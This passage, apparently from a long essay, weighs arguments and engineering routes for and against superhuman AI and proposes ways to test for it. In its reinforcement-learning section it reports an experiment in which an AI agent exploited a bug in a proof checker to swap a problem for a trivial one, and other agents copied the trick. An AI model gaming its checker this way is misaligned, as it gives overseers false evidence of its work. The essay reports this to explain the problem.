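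There is also evidence that people are not near the limit of forecasting skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a famous set of mathematical problems) that year. Chance alone would produce errors in both directions, so repeated errors in one direction suggest that somebody could do better. Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. He also reports that AI is probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

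De Neufville attributes the bots' success to speed. He thinks their judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and a fast machine can do the analysis.

### Learning from people and surpassing them

The most common argument that AI cannot surpass humans is that language models learn from human writing, and a perfect imitation of human writers would write no better than they do.

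A model that learns from many people can be more accurate than any of them, because people make different mistakes. Suppose 25 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right. The majority is right about 98% of the time, and a model that has learned from all 25 can give the majority's answer. It can also combine facts from more sources than any one person has read. But a majority vote preserves the errors that most people share, so a model that had learned only from medieval astronomers would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

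To correct shared errors, a machine needs some other source of information, such as the results of its own attempts. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. It began with random moves and, after three days of playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate professional players. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to train.

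So learning from people doesn't limit a machine to human level at tasks where it can practise and check the result. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general machine couldn't overtake human reasoning and science in the same way. The obvious objection is that novels and peace treaties have no clear test of success like the rules for winning at Go.

People can partly supply the missing verdicts, because recognising good work is easier than producing it. Many readers can tell a great novel from a decent one without being able to write either. A machine that learns from their reactions might write better than any of them, though probably not better than they can recognise. Their ability to recognise quality is therefore a ceiling for some kinds of work, but it is above the level of the best human producer.

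### Chollet's argument from the environment

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that nobody can raise intelligence indefinitely by improving a brain alone, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and wrote that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He compared improving only the brain to trying to increase a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

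In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience, but points out that this doesn't tell us how much. If an AI needs three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the requirement hardly matters. He also notes that people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did. The case of the children doesn't prove that a brain able to develop without other people is impossible, because human babies have always grown up among people and evolution had no reason to make such a brain.

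Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky answers that the differences between human brains are tiny compared with the differences that engineers could create. Nobody has a brain a hundred times the usual size, and nobody can be born with a complicated new mental ability, because evolution cannot easily assemble one in a few individuals. If an ability needed ten genetic parts and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Similarly, the fact that even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that no primate could reach the Moon.

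The chimpanzee example shows that the best minds in a species need not be the best possible. It doesn't show how much room there is above people, which could be much less than the gap between chimpanzees and people.

Chollet argued against the idea that one AI could rapidly improve itself without limit. He did not deny that machines could surpass individuals, and he wrote, "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI." Since the working definition compares a machine with individuals, his argument gives little support to the claim that there is a ceiling at the human level.

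Kevin Kelly makes a better case for a limit set by the environment. In The Technium, he uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because somebody has to do the experiments. Yudkowsky partly agrees, guessing that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, their field might advance only fifty times faster.

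But human scientists have to wait for experiments too, and a machine could still be better at choosing which ones to run. If a drug trial takes five years no matter who designs it, a machine that picks a working drug 20% of the time will still find twice as many per trial as a person who picks one 10% of the time.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, argues that nothing can surpass people in kind. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes people as universal explainers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

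1. A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. Similarly, a mind that can create new explanations and criticise them can, with enough time and memory, understand anything that is understandable.
3. People have such minds, and can extend their memory and speed with tools.
4. So no machine could ever have ideas that people are unable to understand.

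Fox (2024) correctly argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that even a machine with all the resources of the physical world could not compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, cannot. It could only compute some things more efficiently.

Whether people are universal in Deutsch's sense is less certain. Nobody has found an explanation that is beyond all human understanding, but it is hard to see how anyone would recognise one. Still, many gaps that look like differences in kind are only gaps in knowledge. Yudkowsky says that someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not realise it could cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. Deutsch could reply that this person could learn it in an afternoon.

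If Deutsch is right, AI could exceed people only in speed and memory, so the gap would not be like the one between people and ants. But speed and memory can be enough to decide who does a job better. In principle, a person could do by hand what KataGo does when it examines 10 million positions before a move, but at one position a minute, without sleep, this would take nineteen years. Kelly likewise argues that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory.

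### Hoel's superorganism

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks superintelligence is impossible because specialists always beat generalists. In his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he asks readers to imagine a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to survive more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution could never produce such a creature, because adapting to one environment makes an organism less suited to others. Hoel believes minds face the same trade-off. He calls this a "No Free Lunch principle", but says he does not want to rely directly on the theorems of that name.

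Some trade-offs are unavoidable, but they may not matter at the human level. One of Hoel's readers replied that the theorems don't stop people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader compared Hoel's conclusion to saying that no machine can be superhumanly fast because nothing can exceed the speed of light. There may be a boundary at which any improvement in one ability makes another worse, but people may be a long way from it.

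Superhuman AI also only has to beat people, not every specialist. People are a difficult case for Hoel's argument, since they live in deserts, in the Arctic and occasionally in orbit by making clothes and machines instead of changing their bodies. Software can change even more easily.

Hoel wrote the essay in 2017, when he could cite a study in which no game-playing program did well across the full range of games. He has since added that individual systems now do very well at many different tasks, and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still rejects the idea of superintelligence, by which he means something that would make people seem like children at least, and perhaps like ants. A machine could be reliably better than the best people at nearly everything and still fall far short of that.

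### Whether the limit could be us

None of these replies quite answers Kelly's question. He argues that intelligence probably has a limit, since every physical quantity seems to have one, and asks what evidence there is that the limit is above the human level.

A common answer is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limits of computers fell exactly at the level of the best human. Human ability stopped where it did for reasons that have nothing to do with computers. AI Impacts mentions that brains had to run on little energy and that babies' heads had to be small enough for birth. A computer can fill a warehouse and draw as much power as its owners will pay for.

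This assumes that the limits on people and machines have separate causes, which isn't always true. The rules of tic-tac-toe limit both equally, and so does chance when they predict an election. People also design menus and forms to be within their own abilities, which is why they handle them almost perfectly. A machine that could learn only by imitation would also be tied to the human level. The argument therefore has to be made one task at a time, and is strongest for tasks like chess, where the human limit comes from how much a brain can calculate.

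It also assumes that the machine's limit could lie almost anywhere, including below the human level, so the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts that machines will reach that level. It also doesn't establish how far above people the limit is. Kelly suggests that the limit might be only slightly above the human level, which would be enough for a reliable margin over people but not for the godlike machines he is arguing against.

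One way to test whether people and machines share a limit is to see whether machines' progress slows when they reach the human level. Chess programs drew level with the world champion in the 1990s and kept improving. Forecasting bots went from clearly worse than professionals in mid-2025 to about equal a year later. If skilled people are near the limit, the bots should now stay about equal to them; otherwise, the bots should pull ahead.

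## Whether known engineering routes could get there

Forecasting bots, like AI systems in general, can pull ahead only if engineers keep finding ways to improve them. To build a machine that meets the working definition, engineers need computing power, energy and funding for both. They also need something for the machine to learn from and a way to tell good work from bad, and they may need ideas that nobody has had yet.

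Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current method, pre-training followed by post-training, is not enough even for AGI. A model's weights stay fixed once people are using it, so it does not learn on the job as a new employee does. It also struggles when it has to act, see what happens and act again. Many researchers are working on these gaps, but they disagree about whether to extend language models or start with something else.

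### Larger language models

The best-understood route is to train larger models on more data with more computing power. Models then get better at predicting text, and the improvement roughly follows a power law:

$$L = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where

- $L$ is the model's average error in predicting text
- $C$ is the amount of computing that goes into training it
- $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained.

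If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing reduces the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much.

Those returns look very poor, but prediction error is an imperfect measure of ability. Most words are easy to predict, and many of the remaining errors occur where prediction requires knowledge or reasoning, as in the last line of a proof. A small drop in error could therefore mean a large gain in ability, or almost none. Genewein and colleagues consider this the main uncertainty about the route.

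The supply of computing power is easier to forecast. They multiply three trends:

| Trend | Growth per year | Duration so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | six decades |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5-fold | one decade |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | one decade |

The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. "Effective computing power", which counts a better algorithm as extra hardware, therefore grows about tenfold a year, though they warn that each estimate is uncertain.

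The growth in spending has to stop fairly soon, because spending that started at $300 billion and grew 2.5-fold a year would exceed the output of the whole world economy within seven years. Improvements in hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective computing power by 4.5 each year, so a thousandfold increase would take between four and five years instead of three. If progress in algorithms stopped as well, hardware alone would take 17 years. A shortage of money would therefore greatly slow this route but not close it, unless hardware also stopped improving.

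The same trends affect what people can afford to run. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a given computing job falls fourfold a year, one that costs $1 billion now will cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. A superhuman machine that was too expensive to run at first might therefore soon become affordable.

Developers may run short of data before they run short of money. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of high-quality text will run out later this decade. Models can generate more text, but a model trained on its own unfiltered output tends to stop improving or get worse. Developers therefore need a way to keep only the good output.

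Newport says that simply scaling language models "won't be nearly enough". Hardly anyone disagrees with him about pre-training alone, and Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, say the same. But developers now combine pre-training with other methods.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, a model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct answers. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or always fails, so developers look for problems it solves occasionally and move on to harder ones as it improves. This produces new training data without new human text, and it avoids the limit that imitating people places on a model's ability. According to Genewein and colleagues, training of this kind has begun to use as much computing as pre-training, or more.

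Training a model on verdicts about its attempts works best where checking is fast. Suppose a model needs 10,000 verdicts to learn something. If it is writing programs that each take one second to test, it can get them in under three hours. If it is writing business plans that each take a year to succeed or fail, getting them would take ten years, even with a thousand plans running at once. A good simulator would help, but nobody has a good simulator of customers, courts or voters.

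Checkers also have to be right, because a system trained with one will learn to exploit its mistakes. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents picked up the trick, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check, so the problem is likely to be worse elsewhere. It gets worse again above the human level, where there may be no human solution to compare with.

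How far reinforcement learning can go therefore depends on whether practising on mathematics and programming also makes a model better at work that is harder to check, such as law and management. If it does, developers may not need a checker for every task. Otherwise, reinforcement learning will produce a machine that is superhuman at checkable work but only competent at the rest.

### World models

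Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, favour systems built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how each possible action would affect it.

Such a system can learn much of what it needs through self-supervised learning, which trains it to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest. Pre-training on text already works this way, but the data can also be video or robot sensor readings. The system learns a compressed description of the scene, in which the position of a glass matters but the pattern of light on it usually doesn't, so it does not have to predict every pixel. To choose an action, it predicts the results of several and picks the one with the best result. A robot with a good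 world model could predict that pulling a tablecloth would bring down the glass on it, even if the robot had never broken a glass. It could also use the same model for a new goal, which is why Goldfeder and colleagues expect world models to help with tasks the system wasn't trained for.

Errors compound in long plans. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, a plan of a hundred steps has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. The system can check its surroundings and revise its plan as it goes, but it must then notice when its predictions were wrong. It also has to learn which details it can ignore, and these depend on the task, such as whether it is clearing a table or painting a picture of one.

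World models might solve a problem that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. If AI systems can only recombine concepts that people have already formed, they may need to learn new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. The barrier is a conjecture, and few humans have invented a concept as important as gravity. Even if the barrier is real, a machine could meet the working definition by doing most jobs better than the best people using existing concepts, though it would fall short in the most original scientific work.

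World models have no long record of growth from which to forecast progress. Genewein and colleagues say that, of the routes they consider, only scaling has such a record. They also treat world models as one way present methods might develop, so engineers may add them to language models instead of choosing between the two.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would need no theory of intelligence. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to map its neurons and connections, measure how each kind of cell responds to signals, and run the whole network in software. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski mocks the idea of an AI that takes over the world, but he grants that most people will easily accept the brain as ordinary matter, which engineers could copy with enough knowledge and technology.

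Kevin Kelly objects, in one of his five heresies, that software that imitates a brain might need so much time and memory that nobody could afford to run it.

Whether he is right depends on how much detail the copy needs. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each one carries a signal once a second, and a computer needs ten operations to process a signal, the emulation needs $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly what one high-end AI chip can do. Storing the strength of each connection in four bytes takes 400 terabytes, or the memory of a couple of thousand such chips, which a large company could afford. But if the emulation has to include the chemistry inside each cell, it might cost a million times more, and then Kelly would be right for the present. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, it would increase a millionfold in 34 years.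 The cost objection therefore applies only at today's prices, unless the required detail is far greater than that or hardware stops improving.

Scanning is the more immediate obstacle. Even a complete map of the roundworm's neural connections was not enough to model its behaviour, because such a map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

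A successful emulation would also be only as able as the person it copied. To make it superhuman, engineers would have to run many copies faster than a human brain, or modify it without a theory of what they were changing.

### AI that improves AI

AI companies now plan to act on I. J. Good's idea that machines could design better machines. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Newport dismisses this as a warmed-over version of something futurists have said since the 1960s, and as a way to discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

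Some details came out two months after he wrote. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

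The doubling is a rough figure. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was only 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR measured the process that Newport treats as a rhetorical device, and even its lowest estimate is faster than the previous pace.

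A faster pace is different from an explosion. If AI doubles the speed of research once and for all, ten years of progress take five. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Suppose an improvement means halving the computing that a given result takes, and the first halving takes a year:

| Each halving, compared with the one before | Time for ten halvings |
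|---|---|
| takes half as long | just under 2 years |
| takes equally long | 10 years |
| takes 25% longer | about 33 years |

In the top row, the total time never exceeds two years, however many halvings there are. This is impossible in practice, so something would interrupt the process, likely chip factories or slow experiments. In the bottom row, the loop is too weak to sustain the pace, but progress continues.

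Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the real loop resembles the bottom row. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, because progress takes exponentially more resources and ideas get harder to find. When he wrote in September, he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's later report weakens that part of his case, but one measurement of a doubled pace cannot show whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is careful to say that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds.

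Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that improving computer chips at the historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years and a lot of money. But if AI systems could do the researchers' work, and effective computing power grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many of these systems at the same cost after about 15 months. The systems would still have to wait for experiments.

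Naam's argument gives little support to the claim that superhuman AI will never exist. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with nearly any other technology, and he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress and that he might be doing the same.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Recent research on AI researchers' opinions has focused on AI self-improvement, often with very small samples. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions two earlier interview studies, one with eight researchers and one with five. Samples this small are enough to collect arguments but too small to produce meaningful percentages.

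A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked more directly about present methods. Teun van der Weij reports that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Asked how likely "scaling up current approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder reports that 60% expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning to be symbolic, working with explicit rules and symbols as older AI programs did.

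This is the sceptics' best evidence about expert opinion, but it covers only one route. Someone who expects a new method to produce AGI next year should also have answered "very unlikely". The phrase "current approaches" is ambiguous, because respondents may or may not have counted reinforcement learning, which has grown enormously since. The survey is also old for this field.

The most recent detailed forecasts are very different. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a standard very close to the working definition of superhuman AI, will arrive before 2028.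 Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

They reached the date for the AI researcher by several methods:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
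| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these methods rely heavily on information from or about one company. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. To their credit, they admitted that their model had failed, but its failure in August makes it an unreliable basis for predicting a date in 2027.

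Williams doubts such dates because extraordinary predictions usually fail, so people should demand extraordinary evidence for them. But he thinks the enthusiasts have often forecast AI better than their critics. In a 2022 tournament, for instance, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. He knows of no decisive argument against imminent superintelligence, so he thinks sceptics must allow that it might happen.

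His general reason is a much stronger argument against superhuman AI arriving within a few years than against it ever arriving. If it had a 1% chance of arriving each year, it would have a 63% chance of arriving within a century. To keep the total low, a sceptic has to say that the yearly chance is practically zero and will stay there, which requires a reason that will still hold when today's methods are obsolete.

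### From one failed route to none

Each route to superhuman AI can likewise be unlikely to succeed even when the chance that at least one succeeds is close to 50%. If three routes each have a 20% chance, and those chances are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance that at least one succeeds.

The chances may not be independent, because one obstacle could block all three routes. If the obstacle is the only thing that could stop them, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success stays at 20%. In between, the chance is

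$$P = c\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{p}{c}\right)^{n}\right]$$

where

- $c$ is the chance that no shared obstacle exists
- $p$ is each route's overall chance of success, which cannot be greater than $c$
- $n$ is the number of routes, which are independent of one another if there is no shared obstacle.

With three routes at 20% each, this gives:

| Chance that no shared obstacle exists | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
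|---|---|
| 100% | 49% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% |

$P$ can never exceed $c$, however many routes there are, so a sceptic who is confident of a shared obstacle can ignore the number of routes. A sceptic who objects only to particular routes cannot. They could still have separate reasons to give each known route a tiny chance, and three independent routes at 1% each give a combined chance of only about 3%. But "ever" also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, and nobody can have a specific objection to those.

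Progress on one route can also help another. A language model that can't learn on the job might succeed with a memory or a world model developed elsewhere, and AI systems that are good at research might find the missing idea. Genewein and colleagues expect several routes to advance at once and to speed each other up. Counting each route as a separate attempt therefore leaves out the combinations.

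The obstacles to the five routes mostly differ:

| Obstacle | Larger language models | Reinforcement learning | World models | Brain emulation | AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of human text | yes | slightly | slightly | no | depends on the system |
| Slow or faulty checking | slightly | yes | partly | not for human-level ability | yes |
| Missing ideas about learning | yes | yes | yes | no | AI might supply them |
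| Inability to scan a brain | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Cost of computing | yes | yes | yes | yes, but by an unknown amount | yes |
| Worldwide ban | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Cost is the only technical obstacle in the table that affects every route. It could block them all if hardware and algorithms stopped improving before any route succeeded. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics don't require human-level ability to be expensive. Engineers may never come close to that efficiency, but a sceptic would have to explain why they couldn't do so by any method.

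Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems and the Ingenia theorem both concern an obstacle shared by the different routes, which is the right form of argument for the conclusion "unlikely ever". But the theorem covers only learning from human behaviour, so even a repaired proof would leave out emulation and much of reinforcement learning. Newport identifies no shared obstacle. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, which describes what people know in 2026. The same was once true of every invention, and of every machine that nobody ever managed to build, so his point favours neither side.

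A worldwide ban would block every route for as long as governments could enforce it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want something milder, an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Genewein and colleagues think economic and military competition may override attempts to slow down. If a ban held forever, superhuman AI would never be built, but that would be because people had decided against it.

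## What each side would have to show

If somebody builds a machine that meets the working definition of superhuman AI, the claim that nobody ever will is false. No result could prove the claim, because however many machines fail, the next one might work. Landgrebe and Smith accept this about their own thesis, which they call "modal and universal", meaning that it concerns what is possible and covers every machine.

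Failure to build superhuman AI is still evidence that it can't be built. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI is impossible, and that otherwise it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 200 years. After 20 years without it, the chance that it is impossible rises to about 53%, and after 100 years to 67%. The rise is slow because this person expected a long wait even if superhuman AI is possible.

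Showing that something can never be built doesn't always require a theorem. Conservation of energy, which many different kinds of experiments support, is enough to rule out perpetual-motion machines. A sceptic about superhuman AI could look for a similar barrier, such as a process in the brain that no device can reproduce, or a minimum energy requirement too large to meet.

A sceptic without a theorem or a law can make risky predictions, ones that the other side expects to fail. Suppose a sceptic gives a 5% chance that an AI will win a certain literary prize by 2030, and an enthusiast gives 80%. If no AI wins, the result favours the sceptic's view by 0.95 to 0.20, or nearly 5 to 1. A win favours the enthusiast's view by 16 to 1. The prediction that AI will still make silly mistakes next year can't help decide between the two views, because everyone agrees with it.

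People who say superhuman AI is possible also need to make predictions that could fail, since no observation could refute the bare claim that it is possible. In 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. No such system existed by then. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, quotes Musk's guess in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, whose title refers to an investor's offer to bet against it. *2025 in AI predictions* records Anthropic's forecast, now nearly due, of systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. A missed date counts against the forecaster's judgement, but it is hardly any evidence about whether superhuman AI can ever be built.

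### Checks on a claim of impossibility

Four of the requirements for a sound complexity theorem are useful checks on any argument that superhuman AI cannot be built. The argument should define what it rules out, use facts about that thing, and cover every way of building it, without ruling out brains or machines that already exist.

Definitions are a problem even in published theorems. In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy attach the question "definition of superhuman?" to a result about the unpredictability of superhuman AI.

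The Ingenia theorem's proof is inadequate because it uses no facts about human behaviour. Guerzhoy argues more broadly in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that whether machines can learn from experience is a contingent fact about our universe, so an argument that they cannot must include evidence about our universe.

A proof can seem to cover every route and still miss one, as happened in quantum mechanics. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to exclude any deeper theory with "hidden variables", unseen properties that fix the result of each measurement. But David Bohm published such a theory in 1952. Von Neumann had assumed a rule about averages that hidden variables need not satisfy. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recalls that John Bell, before proving his own theorem, explained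 why the earlier impossibility proofs fell far short of their supposed conclusion.

Even a valid theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) illustrates this with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A forest service that needs to combine rankings can change a condition that does not suit its purpose, or adjust its goal, instead of giving up.

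A theorem can rule out an explanation of some behavior without ruling out a machine that produces the behavior. Bell's theorem shows that no theory in which all influences are local can account for certain correlations between distant particles, but a classical machine can print out the same correlations if its parts exchange signals. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015) argues that some of these theorems don't limit what people can build. Likewise, a proof that machines cannot think the way people do might not rule out superhuman AI.

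The check against things that already exist is often the quickest. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof of P≠NP, the widely held belief that no NP-hard problem has a tractable method. Other researchers found within days that it didn't work. According to *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the main reason was that the approach could not separate hard satisfiability puzzles from much easier problems. If a proof implies that easy problems are hard, it contains a mistake, even if nobody has located it.

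An argument could pass all four checks and still be wrong, so somebody would still have to read the proof. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson says that a mathematical paper could likewise show none of his warning signs and still be wrong.

### A test for superhuman AI

An enthusiast with a machine also has work to do, because it is easy to stage a contest that a much weaker machine would win. A convincing test would include the following:

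- a list of kinds of mental work that both sides agree on in advance, from which the organisers draw at random
- individual tasks that the organisers write after the system's training ends
- the best human experts at each task, with the same tools and the same time
- markers who do not know which work came from the machine
- a limit on cost
- some kinds of task that are new to everyone, such as a job with invented rules
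- projects that take weeks or months
- a period in which people try to make the system fail
- a record of all the help that people gave it.

The tasks have to be new. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that if a model has "seen the exam" in training, its score does not show the same thing as a person's score on a first attempt. The tasks also have to be drawn at random, because any other selection favours one side. For example, the creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, tried each question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This is a sensible way to find out what AI cannot do, but a low score on questions chosen because models failed them does not show how often models fail at ordinary work.

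Blind marking is difficult when the machine has a recognisable style, so an editor could first put all the work into one format. The markers should also be people, since Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that language models acting as judges give longer answers higher marks and that citations and formatting affect their marking.

A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, wants the machine to use no more energy or space than a person. Otherwise, the commenter says, it is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. That requirement would test efficiency well, but an employer choosing between a person and a machine cares about how much each costs. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a public bet on AI progress by Marcus and Brundage, suggests a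 limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took at least $15 million of computing. That would have exceeded the limit. If a test's organisers publish the costs, readers can apply whatever limit they prefer.

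Another commenter on Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, since nothing in nature separates one version of a chatbot from the next. Test organisers can settle this by convention, by freezing one version with all its tools and memory and not letting anyone replace it during the test. Marcus and Brundage similarly allow some tailoring to each task but not ten completely separate systems.

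The record of human help matters most when a result is spectacular. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and infers that the AI could not have done it alone. A log of who suggested what would show how much credit each deserves. A second attempt without the mathematician would show more, because it would test whether the AI could do the work alone.

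### How many tasks are enough

If a system has a chance $p$ of losing to the human expert on a task drawn at random, its chance of getting through $n$ independent tasks without a loss is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and $n$ at 300, the chance of no losses is 4.9%. So if a system wins or ties on all 300 tasks, either its loss rate is below about 1% or it got a lucky result that a system with a higher loss rate would get less than one time in twenty. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tasks.

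| Tasks without a loss | Loss rate below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If both sides took "nearly all" tasks in the working definition to mean 95%, a run of 59 tasks without a loss would be enough to show that a system meets it, and so would 300 tasks with no more than eight losses. Even if each task were a three-month project, 59 of them would take about fifteen years of expert labour, which a large company or a government could pay for.

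These figures hold only for the kinds of task on the list. If long projects make up a tenth of mental work and the organisers leave them out, a system could win all 300 contests and still fail at that tenth. The tasks must also differ from one another, because 300 tasks in 30 groups of near-copies provide little more evidence than 30 tasks, which would only bring the limit down to 9.5%.

A random sample of tasks also doesn't show what an opponent could do. KataGo would probably have won 300 ordinary games against professionals, yet it lost nearly every game to a person who knew its blind spot. Results from people who try to break the system therefore need a separate score, which should count for more if the work involves opponents.

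### Tests that people have proposed

Landgrebe and Smith propose a test that nobody can tune a system to pass, using data that developers cannot see during training and that testers continually renew. They expect machines to fail it. Their proposal is much like the test above, but it lacks a pass mark and a human score for comparison. They concede that models show "measurable, if more modest" performance on tests that resist leaks, so failure cannot mean scoring zero.

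In the same paper, they are confident that nobody can design a test of reliability in changing conditions that does not itself become a target for developers. If they are right, nobody can ever run the test they propose, and they could dismiss any machine that passed an actual test as having been tuned for it. To make their prediction risky, they would have to name a test they would accept.

King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* describes another proposal, SuperARC, a test of abstraction and prediction whose answers are harder for developers to train on. It may measure something important, but a high score would not show that a system could run a law firm. If a system did run one better than any lawyer, it would not matter much that it scored poorly on SuperARC.

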